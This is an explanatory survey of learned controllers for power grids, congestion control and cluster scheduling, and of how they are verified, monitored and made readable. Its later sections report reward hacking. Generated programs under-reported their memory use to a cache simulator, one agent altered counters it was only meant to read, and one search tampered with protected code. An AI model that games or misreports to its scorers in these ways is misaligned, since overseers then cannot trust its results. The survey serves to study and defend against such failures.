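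Another option is to make the policy readable. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) proposes training a simpler model to imitate a neural network so operators can audit its recommendations. Operators would still need to check how often the simpler model disagrees with the original, especially in rare emergencies. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), from the AI4REALNET project, treats performance under disturbances as something to measure separately, which could help identify those cases.

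### RAND's simulations of wider AI use

A widely accessible account by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests, based on simulations, that the grid as a whole could start to perform worse as the number of "grid operators with AI capabilities" grows. The underlying working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), did not study control-room assistants.

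The "operators" in the model are power generators and load aggregators, which are companies that manage electricity use for groups of customers. Each generator chooses how much power to produce, and each aggregator chooses how much to consume. Their payoffs depend on costs or benefits and include a large penalty if total production and consumption don't match. The performance measure for the whole system is a single number for social welfare, where higher is better.

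At each step, the simulation randomly selects one participant to reconsider its choice, unless a communication fault has cut it off. The participant chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{T u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{T u(b)}},$$

where $u(a)$ is its payoff and $T$ determines how strongly it favours better actions. The formula stays the same throughout the simulation. None of the participants is a learned controller, and "AI-enabled" simply means that the researchers gave a participant different settings.

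Tapia and colleagues tested four possible advantages of AI, one at a time. AI-enabled participants could consider every available action instead of only those close to their current one, make decisions more often, have fewer communication faults, or favour the best action more strongly. They varied the number of AI-enabled generators and aggregators from one of each to twelve of each, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for every combination.

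Welfare declined only when participants had the wider choice of actions. With one or three AI-enabled participants of each type, welfare rose steadily and ended at about −15,000 on average. With larger numbers, it rose faster at first, but in more of the simulations it later fell towards a stable level of about −4.5 million. When all participants could consider only nearby actions, welfare settled at about −970,000, so a few AI-enabled participants improved the result considerably in this model.

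The formula helps explain why. Suppose each inferior action is about 0.7% ($e^{-5}$) as likely as the best one. The participant then picks an inferior action 2.6% of the time when there are four of them and 57% of the time when there are 200. Some of the 200 are also much further from its current choice, so a mistake can cause a large mismatch between production and consumption that the next participant cannot correct.

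This looks more like a result of giving participants many more bad options, without making them better at avoiding those options, than a general danger of AI. Tapia and colleagues tested better choices separately but did not report combining them with the wider range of actions. A company buying a forecasting system would presumably want both.

According to RAND's popular account, participants without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. In the working paper, however, these participants have no understanding to begin with, and their small moves help to stabilise the system.

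The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they based it on. The paper had not been formally peer reviewed. Its results are a reason to test what happens when many companies adopt similar tools, but they are weak evidence about an assistant that recommends switching actions to one control room. Tests with controllers that learn, like those already run on several senders sharing a network link, would be more informative.

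## Internet congestion control with several learners on one link

Each computer sending data over a shared internet link chooses its own rate, and nobody sets the total. The senders affect one another only through the link, so researchers can test directly how several learned controllers interact. RAND's grid simulations could not show this because their participants did not learn. In some of these tests, one learned sender left almost no bandwidth for the others. The controllers are also small enough that researchers have tried to prove mathematically how they will behave.

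### How senders share a link

Data travels in packets. When packets arrive faster than the link can carry them, they wait in a queue called the buffer, and the link drops packets once the buffer is full. A sender doesn't know the link's capacity or how many other senders share it. It has only the receiver's acknowledgements, which take longer to arrive as the queue grows and never arrive for dropped packets. Congestion control is the rule that turns these signals into a sending rate.

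The classic rule in TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, is additive increase, multiplicative decrease. A sender raises its rate by a fixed amount at regular intervals and cuts it by a fraction, such as half, when it loses packets. Suppose two senders have 90 and 10 Mbit/s of a 100 Mbit/s link. After a loss, both halve their rates, to 45 and 5. Each then adds 25 before the link is full again, bringing them to 70 and 30. The next two rounds end at 60 and 40, then 55 and 45. The gap halves each round, although neither sender knows the other's rate.

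This works less well when one sender's packets have a longer round trip than the other's, as Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) note in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*. Conventional rules can also waste capacity. CUBIC, Linux's default TCP variant, slows down after any loss, even one caused by a weak radio signal. According to *Fair-Aurora* (2026), CUBIC may use as little as 60 to 70% of a wireless link whose capacity keeps changing.

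### Aurora's inputs, action and reward

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained a controller called Aurora to manage congestion better. Aurora divides time into short intervals and calculates three statistics for each. The latency gradient measures how fast the delay is growing or shrinking. The latency ratio is the current delay divided by the connection's lowest delay so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged, so it is 2 when half the packets are lost.

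A network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units takes in a short history of these statistics and puts out one number, $a_t$. The new sending rate $x_t$ is

$$x_t = \begin{cases} x_{t-1}(1+\alpha a_t) & \text{if } a_t \ge 0,\\ x_{t-1}/(1-\alpha a_t) & \text{if } a_t < 0,\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.025$. An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and at that pace it doubles in 28 intervals.

The reward for each interval is

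$$r = 10 \times \text{throughput} - 1000 \times \text{latency} - 2000 \times \text{loss},$$

where throughput is in packets per second, latency is in seconds and loss is the fraction of packets that the receiver did not acknowledge. One more packet per second is therefore worth 10 milliseconds of delay or half a percentage point of loss. Jay and colleagues chose the weights to balance throughput and latency on their training links, which carried 100 to 500 packets per second.

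These weights are sensible for a sender that has a link to itself. When the sender fully uses a 500-packet link, the throughput term is 5,000. Sending twice as fast delivers nothing extra. It either loses half the packets, which lowers the reward by 1,000, or fills the buffer, which adds delay and lowers the reward even more.

Aurora did well when tested alone. It learned to keep sending through random losses that made CUBIC slow down. Although its training links carried only 1.2 to 6 Mbit/s, it used nearly all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 Mbit/s.

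### What the reward leaves out

Aurora's reward has no term for anybody else's throughput. The usual measure of how evenly $n$ senders share a link is Jain's fairness index,

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the throughput of sender $i$. It equals 1 when all the shares are equal and $1/n$ when one sender has everything. For a 90 to 10 split, it is $100^2/(2 \times 8{,}200)$, or about 0.61.

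| Learned sender / other sender (Mbit/s) | Learned sender's throughput term | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 41,667 | 1.00 |
| 60 / 40 | 50,000 | 0.96 |
| 90 / 10 | 75,000 | 0.61 |
| 100 / 0 | 83,333 | 0.50 |

The table uses packets of 12,000 bits, as in Aurora's training. Moving from an even split to a 90/10 split in the learned sender's favor raises its throughput term by 33,333. The loss penalty cannot exceed 2,000, and the delay would have to grow by 33 seconds to cancel the gain. The link carries 100 Mbit/s in every row, so an operator monitoring only total traffic would see no difference. This is scope misspecification, because the reward measures the right things for only one of the link's users.

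Training several senders together on this reward would not necessarily make them share the link. Suppose two senders use a link that carries 500 packets per second and has almost no buffer, so it drops the same fraction of each sender's packets. Each can send at 250 or 500 packets per second. The table gives one sender's reward, leaving out latency, which is the same for both senders.

| | The other sends 250 | The other sends 500 |
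|---|---|---|
| This one sends 250 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| This one sends 500 | 2,667 | 1,500 |

Each sender scores higher by sending at 500, whatever the other does. If both do this, each scores 1,500 instead of 2,500, and the link drops half of the traffic. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The reward of an earlier learning controller, PCC Vivace, multiplies the loss penalty by the sender's own rate, so a faster sender receives a larger penalty for the same loss rate.

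Aurora trained alone, so it could not have learned to exploit other senders, but Jay and colleagues warned that it might still treat them unfairly. They also warned that a controller trained in competition with TCP might learn to cause packet losses so that TCP would back off and free up capacity.

### Learned senders in company

Later tests confirmed the first warning. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024), Liao, Tian and colleagues ran several flows (streams of data from one sender to one receiver) over an 80 Mbit/s link with a large buffer. Aurora left no bandwidth for the other flows. In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), two Aurora senders trained together in a simulator never settled into stable rates. Mazilu and colleagues had earlier found that Aurora performed poorly, particularly when several flows competed with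 each other or with TCP.

Liao and colleagues blame the reward, which favours throughput and does not account for sharing. The training conditions probably contributed too. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) notes that Aurora was trained mostly at low congestion, with one sender on one link.

Aurora's formulas suggest a third reason. Its inputs do not include its own sending rate, and its action multiplies that rate. Two Aurora senders at 90 and 10 Mbit/s with the same delays and losses would choose the same $a_t$, multiply their rates by the same factor and keep their nine-to-one ratio. TCP closes the gap because each sender adds the same amount, which is a much larger proportional increase for the slower one. Real senders don't receive identical signals, so this can explain only part of the unfairness.

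Orca, a later controller, uses TCP CUBIC to make fine adjustments to the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit, while a neural network periodically multiplies the window by a factor between a quarter and four. Orca's designers expected it to inherit TCP's fairness. Mazilu and colleagues tested this by starting one flow on a 100 Mbit/s link, adding a second a quarter of the way through, and comparing their throughput near the end. When the buffer could hold exactly as much data as the link had in transit, one Orca flow consistently got more than twice the other's throughput. CUBIC was substantially fairer in this test. Liao and colleagues suggest that Orca's network can cancel the slowdown after a loss, and TCP's fairness depends on that slowdown.

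The conventional controllers were not always fair either. With a buffer four times larger, CUBIC's flows converged slowly, and a second flow using BBRv3, a controller that estimates the link's capacity, sometimes never got a fair share.

### Training for fairness

Liao and colleagues include fairness directly in the reward. Their controller, Astraea, trains with two to five flows on the same link. All the flows use one policy and receive one shared reward, a weighted sum of total throughput and penalties for delay, loss, unequal shares and unstable rates. During training, the neural network that estimates future reward receives information about every flow. The policy uses only its own sender's measurements, both in training and once deployed.

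The penalty for unequal shares is the standard deviation of the flows' average throughputs divided by their total. Liao and colleagues chose it over Jain's index because the index barely changes near an even split. Going from 50/50 to 60/40 lowers Jain's index by only 0.038, so correcting the difference would barely improve the reward. The same change raises their penalty from 0 to 0.10 by the printed formula, though they report a change of 0.19. They chose the weights for the five aims through an extensive search.

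In their tests, Astraea's average Jain fairness index was 0.991, which for two senders means a split of about 55 to 45. Mazilu and colleagues confirmed that Astraea shares well, but found that fairness declined when both flows had round trips of 160 to 200 milliseconds, beyond the 10 to 140 milliseconds covered in training. They also noticed that the published code turned on fair queuing in the test links. With fair queuing, the link gives each flow a turn, so even an aggressive sender can appear to share. They describe Astraea's convergence without fair queuing as very good but not exceptional.

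Another controller, Sage, learned from recordings of existing congestion controllers, including recordings chosen to show how to share a link with TCP. Mazilu and colleagues found it fair in most of their tests with equal round-trip times, but its rate oscillated in conditions outside its training range.

Researchers have tried other fixes. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds hand-written constraints to Aurora's training to stop it from raising its rate continuously. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) replaces the trained policy with a language model and runs three such senders on one link. In one version, the senders repeatedly overshot, lost packets and cut back sharply. Their long-term average rates were close, but their rates at any moment differed widely. A video call would suffer from those swings, so an auditor should measure fairness over seconds as well as over the whole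 run.

### Proving a property of a small network

Unlike a test on chosen inputs, formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a given range, even if there are infinitely many. Suppose an operator wants the rule "do not raise the rate while delay keeps growing". A toy controller has one input $g$, the growth in delay, and one hidden unit $h$. It raises the rate when its output $y$ is positive:

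$$h = \max(0,\; 2g - 0.5), \qquad y = 0.4 - h.$$

1. The engineer writes down what would break the rule. Here it is a value of $g$ between 0.1 and 1 for which $y$ is greater than 0.
2. The verification program replaces the hidden unit with two cases. Either $2g - 0.5$ is at most 0 and $h$ is 0, or it is positive and $h$ equals $2g - 0.5$. Each case contains only linear equations and inequalities.
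3. A solver looks for a solution in each case. In the first, $g = 0.2$ gives $y = 0.4$. This is a counterexample, because the controller raises the rate while delay is growing.
4. The engineer can retrain the controller, add a rule that overrides it or change the property. If the property covers only growth of 0.5 or more, the first case is impossible, and in the second $y = 0.9 - 2g$, which is never above −0.1. No solution exists, so the property holds for every input in the range.

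Aurora's 48 hidden units would give up to $2^{48}$ combinations of cases, about 281 trillion. Solvers avoid checking most of them by ruling out large groups at once, but the work can still grow exponentially with the network's size. Small networks, or simpler models distilled from large ones, are therefore much easier to verify.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, applied this method to Aurora with a tool called whiRL. To check properties that concern the controller's behavior over time, whiRL makes a copy of the network for each step and links the copies by requiring each step's inputs to contain the previous step's history, shifted by one place, plus a new measurement. For a property such as "the rate must eventually rise", the tool searches for a loop in which the controller returns to an earlier state without raising its rate.

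| Network conditions | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay near its minimum, no loss | The rate eventually changes | No counterexample in up to 10 steps |
| Delay near its minimum, no loss | The rate eventually rises | Violated, with a counterexample of two steps |
| Delay near its minimum, at least half the packets lost | The rate falls at the next step | Violated, with a counterexample of one step |
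| Delay near its minimum, at least half the packets lost | The rate eventually falls | No counterexample in up to 8 steps |

In the counterexample to the second property, the controller kept lowering its rate until it reached the minimum and stayed there, even though the link was in excellent condition. In the counterexample to the third, it held its rate steady despite heavy losses. Eliyahu and colleagues checked the network throughout training. The two violated properties never held, and the other two held from the first episode onwards, so the failures did not result from stopping training too early.

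Most checks took seconds. For the last property, the time rose from seconds for three steps to hours for eight, and for nine steps the tool had no answer after 24 hours. A search limited to eight steps can't rule out a violation that takes nine. *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents a later version of the tool that extends the method to more complex properties. Its additions include k-induction, which proves a property for runs of any length by showing that it holds for the first few steps, and that whenever it holds for that many steps in a row, it also holds for the next one.

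The results apply to a slightly different network from the original Aurora. The solver could not handle Aurora's smooth activation functions, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced them with two-case functions and retrained the network, which earned similar rewards. They counted delay as "near its minimum" when it was within 1% of the lowest so far. They acknowledge that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and a controller that passes at 1% could fail at 2%.

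### Rewarding the controller for passing the check

Finding a counterexample doesn't repair the controller, and a retrained controller may fail in a new way. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) describe a training method, since renamed Canopy, that rewards a controller for coming closer to a proof that it satisfies a chosen property. They applied it to Orca, whose network has two hidden layers of 256 units. Their main property requires that the controller not enlarge its congestion window if the queuing delay has recently been high, and not shrink the window if the delay has been low.

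The method runs the network on a whole range of inputs at once. In the toy controller, values of $g$ from 0.1 to 1 give $h$ from 0 to 1.5 and outputs from −1.1 to 0.4. Outputs at or below 0 are permitted, and they cover 1.1 of the range's width of 1.5, so the controller scores 0.73. A score of 1 proves that every output is permitted, and this proof is called a certificate. Dividing the inputs into smaller ranges gives more precise results. For $g$ above 0.55, the outputs run from −1.1 to −0.2, so that part of the range gets a certificate.

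C3 adds this score to the ordinary reward, with a weight of 0.25. It therefore trades the property off against performance and does not guarantee that the controller always satisfies it. In tests on 22 simulated and recorded links, C3 was fully certified at 50 to 66% of steps for the high-delay part and 62 to 71% for the low-delay part, roughly two to six times Orca's share. Some of the uncertified steps may be safe, because the calculated range can include outputs that the network would never produce. The certificates vary only the delay and hold the other inputs at their measured values.

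During Orca's own training, its score on the property fell as its ordinary reward rose, which is an example of the problem the method addresses.

The rule also cut 95th-percentile delay on links with large buffers by 29 to 78% compared with Orca. When the measurements contained 5% random noise, Orca's link use fell by up to 18%, while that of a version of C3 trained for robustness fell by at most 2%. However, training slowed from 29.6 rounds per second to 6.2, and use of highly variable links with large buffers fell by 7.5%. Raising the weight on the property to 0.75 cut delays by a further 42% but reduced link use by about 10%.

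A verified property can still be a poor proxy for what people want. Suppose two senders at 90 and 10 Mbit/s both raise their rates by 10% when delay is low and lower them by 10% when it is high. Both follow the two parts of C3's rule perfectly, but their shares stay at nine to one. None of the four properties that Eliyahu and colleagues checked refers to another sender. An auditor told only that the controller had been "formally verified" might assume that it shares the link fairly.

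Proving fairness would require a model of the link and of the other senders, including when they start and which rules they follow. The proof would hold only as far as the model matched the real link. C3 can't yet handle fairness or other properties of action sequences, because they depend on how the network responds.

### Handing control back to a conventional rule

Another safeguard is to detect when conditions differ from those in training and switch to a conventional controller. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three warning signals for triggering the switch, using video streaming rather than congestion control. The learned controller, Pensieve, chose the picture quality for each few seconds of video, and the fallback was a simple rule based on how much video the player had already downloaded.

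- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A detector learns what recent network speeds looked like in training and flags anything outside that region.
- **Disagreement about actions.** Five policies, trained from different random starting weights, choose different actions.
- **Disagreement about value.** Five networks give different estimates of the future reward under the same policy.

The researchers trained and tested Pensieve on six sets of network conditions, which gave 30 pairs in which the training and test conditions differed. In most of those pairs, Pensieve did worse than the simple rule, and in some it did worse than choosing the quality at random. All three signals improved the average and the worst result. Disagreement about actions was the least reliable signal, and its average result was still worse than random choice. This is probably because good policies can choose different actions, so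 they often disagree even in familiar conditions. The detector for unfamiliar inputs had the best average result and the best worst-case result. It was also the quickest to train, taking less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each extra policy.

False alarms make the system switch to the simple rule when the learned controller would have done better. To reduce them, the input detector had to flag three samples in a row before the system switched. If it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar samples independently, it would flag all three samples in a given run about once in 8,000 times. Real errors are more likely to cluster, because neighbouring samples share most of their measurements. Rotman and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, but their results show that false alarms lowered performance. In familiar conditions, every version with a fallback scored lower than Pensieve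 alone, though still higher than the simple rule.

Jay and colleagues had suggested a similar fallback for Aurora. It could help when a link behaves strangely, but it would probably not detect unfairness. Once Aurora has crowded other senders off a link, its delays and losses resemble those of a sender with the link to itself, which is what it trained on. The unfairness would show up in the other senders' throughput, and a network operator who compared the flows at the link would see it.

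### Use outside the laboratory

Mazilu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that learning-based congestion control was "in its early days" and needed substantial research before it could produce deployable systems. Liao and colleagues tested Astraea over the real internet, where it had 3.1 times Orca's throughput and 1.4 times lower latency than BBR. But none of the studies discussed here documents a learned congestion controller carrying everyday internet traffic.

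The software is also hard to install and compare. Orca and Astraea need modified versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Sage's designers supplied only a prebuilt older kernel, which Mazilu and colleagues could not run directly on their machine. They wanted to test more recent controllers but could not find the code or clear instructions for reproducing the results.

Wider use of learned senders would raise a question of responsibility that doesn't arise in a cooling plant, because the company that installs one gets the extra speed while other users of the link lose throughput. The company has little reason to monitor that loss. The network operator can protect those users without inspecting anyone's controller by turning on fair queuing, the same setting that made Astraea's tests hard to interpret.

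## Cluster schedulers written as readable code

Senders on a network link each choose their own rate, but a computing cluster usually has one scheduler that places jobs from many teams on hundreds or thousands of shared machines. Researchers have trained neural networks to do this. Google has instead used a language model to write a six-line scheduling rule. An engineer can read such a rule before it goes live, but the search that produced it maximised a proxy, as reinforcement learning does.

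### Stranded capacity

Each task needs processor cores and memory. Suppose a machine has 16 cores and 64 GB of memory, and the scheduler gives it four tasks that each use 2 cores and 16 GB. The tasks use all the memory but only 8 cores. The other 8 cores are stranded, because no new task can run without memory.

Suppose a second machine of the same size runs four tasks that each use 4 cores and 8 GB. It has no free cores and 32 GB of stranded memory. If the scheduler had put two tasks of each kind on each machine, both machines would have 4 cores and 16 GB free, which is enough for one more task of either kind. A real scheduler can't plan this neatly because the jobs that will arrive next are unknown. It also has to finish jobs quickly and divide the machines among the jobs' owners.

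### Decima, a neural scheduler

*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) describes Decima, a scheduler trained for Spark, which splits large data-processing jobs across many machines. A Spark job consists of stages, some of which can't start until others finish. Processes called executors carry out the tasks in each stage. Decima chooses which stage to run next and how many executors that stage's job may hold.

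For each stage, Decima receives five measurements: the number of tasks left, their average duration, the number of executors working on the stage, the number of free executors, and whether those free executors already belong to the job. A graph neural network combines these measurements along the links between stages, then summarises each job and the whole cluster. The same 12,736 weights therefore work for any number of jobs of any shape.

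The reward after the $k$th action is

$$r_k = -(t_k - t_{k-1})\,J_k,$$

where $t_k$ is the time of the action and $J_k$ is the number of unfinished jobs since the previous one. Each job adds one second of penalty for every second it stays in the cluster, so the total penalty is the sum of the jobs' completion times. Suppose two jobs arrive together, and one needs the whole cluster for 10 minutes and the other for 1 minute.

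| Order | Completion times (minutes) | Total penalty | Average completion time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long job first | 10 and 11 | $2 \times 10 + 1 \times 1 = 21$ | 10.5 |
| Short job first | 1 and 11 | $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 10 = 12$ | 6 |

When jobs keep arriving, the average number in the system is, by Little's law, their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. If a job arrives every 45 seconds and two are unfinished on average, each spends an average of 90 seconds in the cluster. The scheduler can't change the arrival rate, so it can reduce the average number of unfinished jobs only by reducing their average completion time.

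Mao and colleagues tested Decima against several conventional rules on a cluster of 25 worker machines. When 20 jobs arrived at once, Decima's average job completion time was 21% lower than the best rule's, even though the researchers had tuned that rule for each experiment. When jobs arrived continuously, Decima's average was 29% lower than that of the only rule that could keep up, and jobs ran about twice as fast in the busiest period. In simulations where tasks also had different memory needs, Decima beat the best alternative by 32% on records from Alibaba's production clusters and by 43% on a standard set of database queries.

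Decima's advantage over the tuned rule depended on the workload it trained on. In a test where jobs arrived every 45 seconds, the tuned rule averaged 91 seconds per job. Decima averaged 65 seconds if it had trained on that arrival rate, 82 if it had trained on a mixture of rates, and 105 if it had trained on jobs arriving every 75 seconds.

### What the average hides

Decima's reward counts each unfinished job once, whatever its size, so the easiest way to lower the penalty is usually to finish small jobs quickly. Average job completion time can therefore improve while a few teams' large jobs finish very late.

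On the Alibaba records, Decima finished jobs of all sizes faster than the best alternative, although small jobs gained most. But two ways of training it produced policies that starved large jobs.

Decima, a cluster scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, was at first trained in runs that ended at a predictable time. It learned to put off large jobs until after the end, when they no longer added to the penalty. In continuous use there is no end, so some jobs waited indefinitely. Mao and colleagues fixed this by ending each training run at a random time, drawn so that the time already elapsed did not help predict the time left.

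The other mistake was training only on batches of jobs that all arrived at the start. Leaving the large jobs until last works well for a batch because the small ones eventually run out, but when small jobs keep arriving, the large ones never start. Above 65% load, the policy trained on batches had a worse average than the tuned rule. In both cases, the same reward function worked well elsewhere, and the mistake was in the period over which training summed it.

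Mao and colleagues suggest other rewards, such as one based on the 90th percentile of completion times or one with a large penalty for each missed deadline. They leave guaranteed fairness to future work. With any reward, an operator can log the longest current wait and completion times by team and job size. The operator would see a starved job in these logs long before it affected the average much.

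### The rule AlphaEvolve wrote for Google

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used a program search to improve the rule that Borg, Google's scheduler, uses to rank machines for a job.

1. Engineers mark the code that may change and supply a function that scores each version. For Borg, they started from the rule already in production.
2. AlphaEvolve selects an earlier program from a database and puts it into a prompt, along with other programs and their scores.
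3. A language model proposes an edit to the program.
4. The scoring function runs the edited program. For Borg, this meant simulating Google's data centres on past snapshots of their jobs and capacity.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the program and its score to the database and starts again.

Google tested the resulting rule on recent data that the search had not used, then deployed it across all its data centres. If a job would take a share $c$ of a machine's free cores and a share $m$ of its free memory, the rule is

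$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Borg tends to choose the machine with the highest score, though it also accounts for other objectives. The table shows the scores of three machines for a job that needs 2 cores and 8 GB.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory (GB) | $c$ | $m$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 16 | 64 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |
| Half full | 8 | 32 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |
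| Short of memory | 12 | 16 | 0.167 | 0.5 | −4.00 |

The two ratios add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ. The rule therefore avoids machines where the job would use up memory much faster than cores, which could leave the remaining cores without enough memory to run other jobs.

An engineer can learn much more by reading the formula for a few minutes. If two machines are equally balanced, it ranks the emptier one higher, which could leave fewer empty machines for a very large job unless Borg's other objectives prevent it. The formula has no term for the job's owner, its urgency or how long it will run. It would also divide by zero if a job requested no memory, so somebody should check that this can't happen.

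Readable code can still have misleading variable names. The printed version calls the two shares `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`, but "residual" normally means what is left over. A reader who trusted the names would think the rule prefers machines with little room left after placing the job, when it does the opposite.

Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. They write that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulations, but they give no range for the figure and do not describe the comparison behind it. Google DeepMind (2025) added in its announcement that the rule had been in production for over a year. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year in public, describes it as a core part of the company's infrastructure and adds results for caches and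 databases, but has no new figure for Borg. The 0.7% is plausible and quite modest, but it is the company's own estimate.

Google chose readable code over deep reinforcement learning, according to Novikov and colleagues, because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no results for the neural alternative, so the size of the performance advantage is unknown. The code is also safe partly because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule would waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine that is too small. This protection doesn't depend on readability and would also apply to a neural network.

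*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since applied program search to ten similar tasks in computer systems. Most searches took a few hours and cost less than $30. In one task, the program had to finish jobs by a deadline using cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time, and it saved an average of 7% more than the best published method. In another, about the cost of moving data between clouds, the search found no improvement. Cheng and colleagues could easily understand the programs in all their case studies because each search changed only a small piece of code. They expect later searches to change several components at once, which would make the results harder to read.

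### Programs that exploited their scorers

A program search keeps whatever scores well, so it can exploit a faulty score as readily as a trained network can. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening when a language model wrote rules for a cache, a small, fast memory that holds data likely to be needed again. The rule decides what to discard when the cache is full, and its score depends on how many requests the cache can answer.

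Several of the programs, including the one with the best score, stored up to 40 bytes of bookkeeping for each object but reported only 16. The simulator used the reported figure to decide whether another object would fit. With 100-byte objects, it could count 116 bytes each instead of 140 and let in about 21% more objects than the cache would hold. After Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the programs by hand, the best one improved on a first-in, first-out rule by 1.2 to 13.7%, depending on the workload.

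A coding agent also attempted the same task ten times. Four of the ten programs changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. One program had a memory error that never showed up in testing.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a simpler failure in a search for rules to shrink the working memory of language models. Two of four early runs scored 95.6, exactly the same as with no shrinking, because their programs had lost the step that limits how many items to keep. The programs kept everything, and the scorer didn't check how many items they kept. The researchers added that check. A later search got a high score by tampering with code it was supposed to leave alone, so they discarded that result and reported an earlier program instead.

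Reward hacking is also a frequent failure in experiments with AlphaEvolve, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the system. One user reported a program that created a new kind of list and redefined what its length meant. A separate AI critic reviewed each experiment's set-up and caught many common loopholes before the search began, but others emerged during the search. Catching them early matters because the search builds new programs from the highest-scoring earlier ones. A single cheat with an inflated score can therefore become the parent of most later programs, according to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026). The paper's remedy is a second agent that reads each program and excludes suspected cheats from the pool of parents.

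Borg's rule had little scope to inflate its score in these ways. It receives four numbers and returns one, so it could not change the simulator's records. Its score could still have been inflated by some difference between the simulator and the real data centres, so the measurements after deployment matter more than the simulated score.

Dwivedula and colleagues apply the same principle more generally. In their system, Vulcan, the language model writes only small functions that rank options or calculate a value, while code written by engineers keeps the records. The functions are in a restricted language without recursion, unlimited loops or direct access to memory, so they always finish and can't corrupt anything. Giving the model too narrow a role removes most of the benefit. When it could only choose among eight objects shortlisted by an existing rule, the result was barely better than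 that rule alone. These restrictions also can't establish that the score measures what the operator wants.

### Distilling a network into a tree

An engineer can try to make an existing neural policy readable through distillation, which means training a simpler model to imitate it. The simpler model is usually a decision tree, a branching series of questions such as "is more than 8 GB free?" that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a popular distillation method.

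1. Run the neural network and record each state it reaches and the action it takes.
2. Give each recorded state a weight that reflects how much the choice of action matters there.
3. Draw a sample of the records, favouring those with high weights, and train a tree on it.
4. Run the tree, record the states it reaches, and add them to the collection with the action the network would have taken in each.
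5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times and keep the tree that performs best in tests.

The weight in step 2 is

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the return that the network can expect from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the return if it first takes action $a$. Suppose the worst choice of machine usually lowers the return by 0.1, but lowers it by 20 when memory is nearly full. VIPER is then 200 times as likely to draw a given record of the second kind, so the tree uses more of its questions on decisions with serious consequences.

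Step 4 is needed because a tree that copies the network slightly wrongly will drift into situations the network never reached, and without this step it would have no examples of what to do there. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those from DAgger, an older method without the weights, but finds that they don't achieve the best balance of size and performance.

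Distilling a scheduler like Decima into a decision tree would take extra work, because an ordinary tree needs a fixed list of inputs and Decima's input varies with the number of jobs and the number of stages in each. Someone would first have to choose a few summary figures, such as the work left in each of the five smallest jobs, and the tree could use only those.

Networked systems are a more natural fit. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) presents Metis, a tool that converts controllers such as Pensieve, which selects video quality, into decision trees that perform about as well as larger models. The neural networks it converted were fairly small, with fewer than ten hidden layers, and according to the paper, Metis can't interpret every kind of networking system.

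Trustee, which Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) present in *AI/ML for Network Security*, helps find faults in a trained model. It uses the model and its data to produce a decision tree that closely imitates the model, along with a report on whether to trust the model. Jacobs and colleagues applied it to published models for network security and found shortcuts, misleading correlations, and poor handling of data unlike the training set. For example, a detector might learn to recognise attacks by a port number that happened to appear in every recorded attack. It would be very accurate on similar recordings, but a tree whose first question was about that port number would reveal the shortcut. Kumar and Thing (2024) have since used Trustee in *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Machine Learning-based IoT Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. All of these models classify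 traffic rather than control anything, but a scheduler that relied on, say, the hour of the day could have the same fault.

### Checking a controller by reading it

Reading the code is a good way to find a missing condition. An engineer who knew that the cache rule should limit the number of items could see that the limit was missing, though testing only the score had not revealed it. In a neural network, the same omission would be spread across thousands of weights.

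This advantage shrinks quickly as the tree grows. A tree up to ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves. An engineer can explain any decision by following at most ten answers, but will struggle to say what the whole tree does. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER, whose deeper trees people can trace but can't work through by hand.

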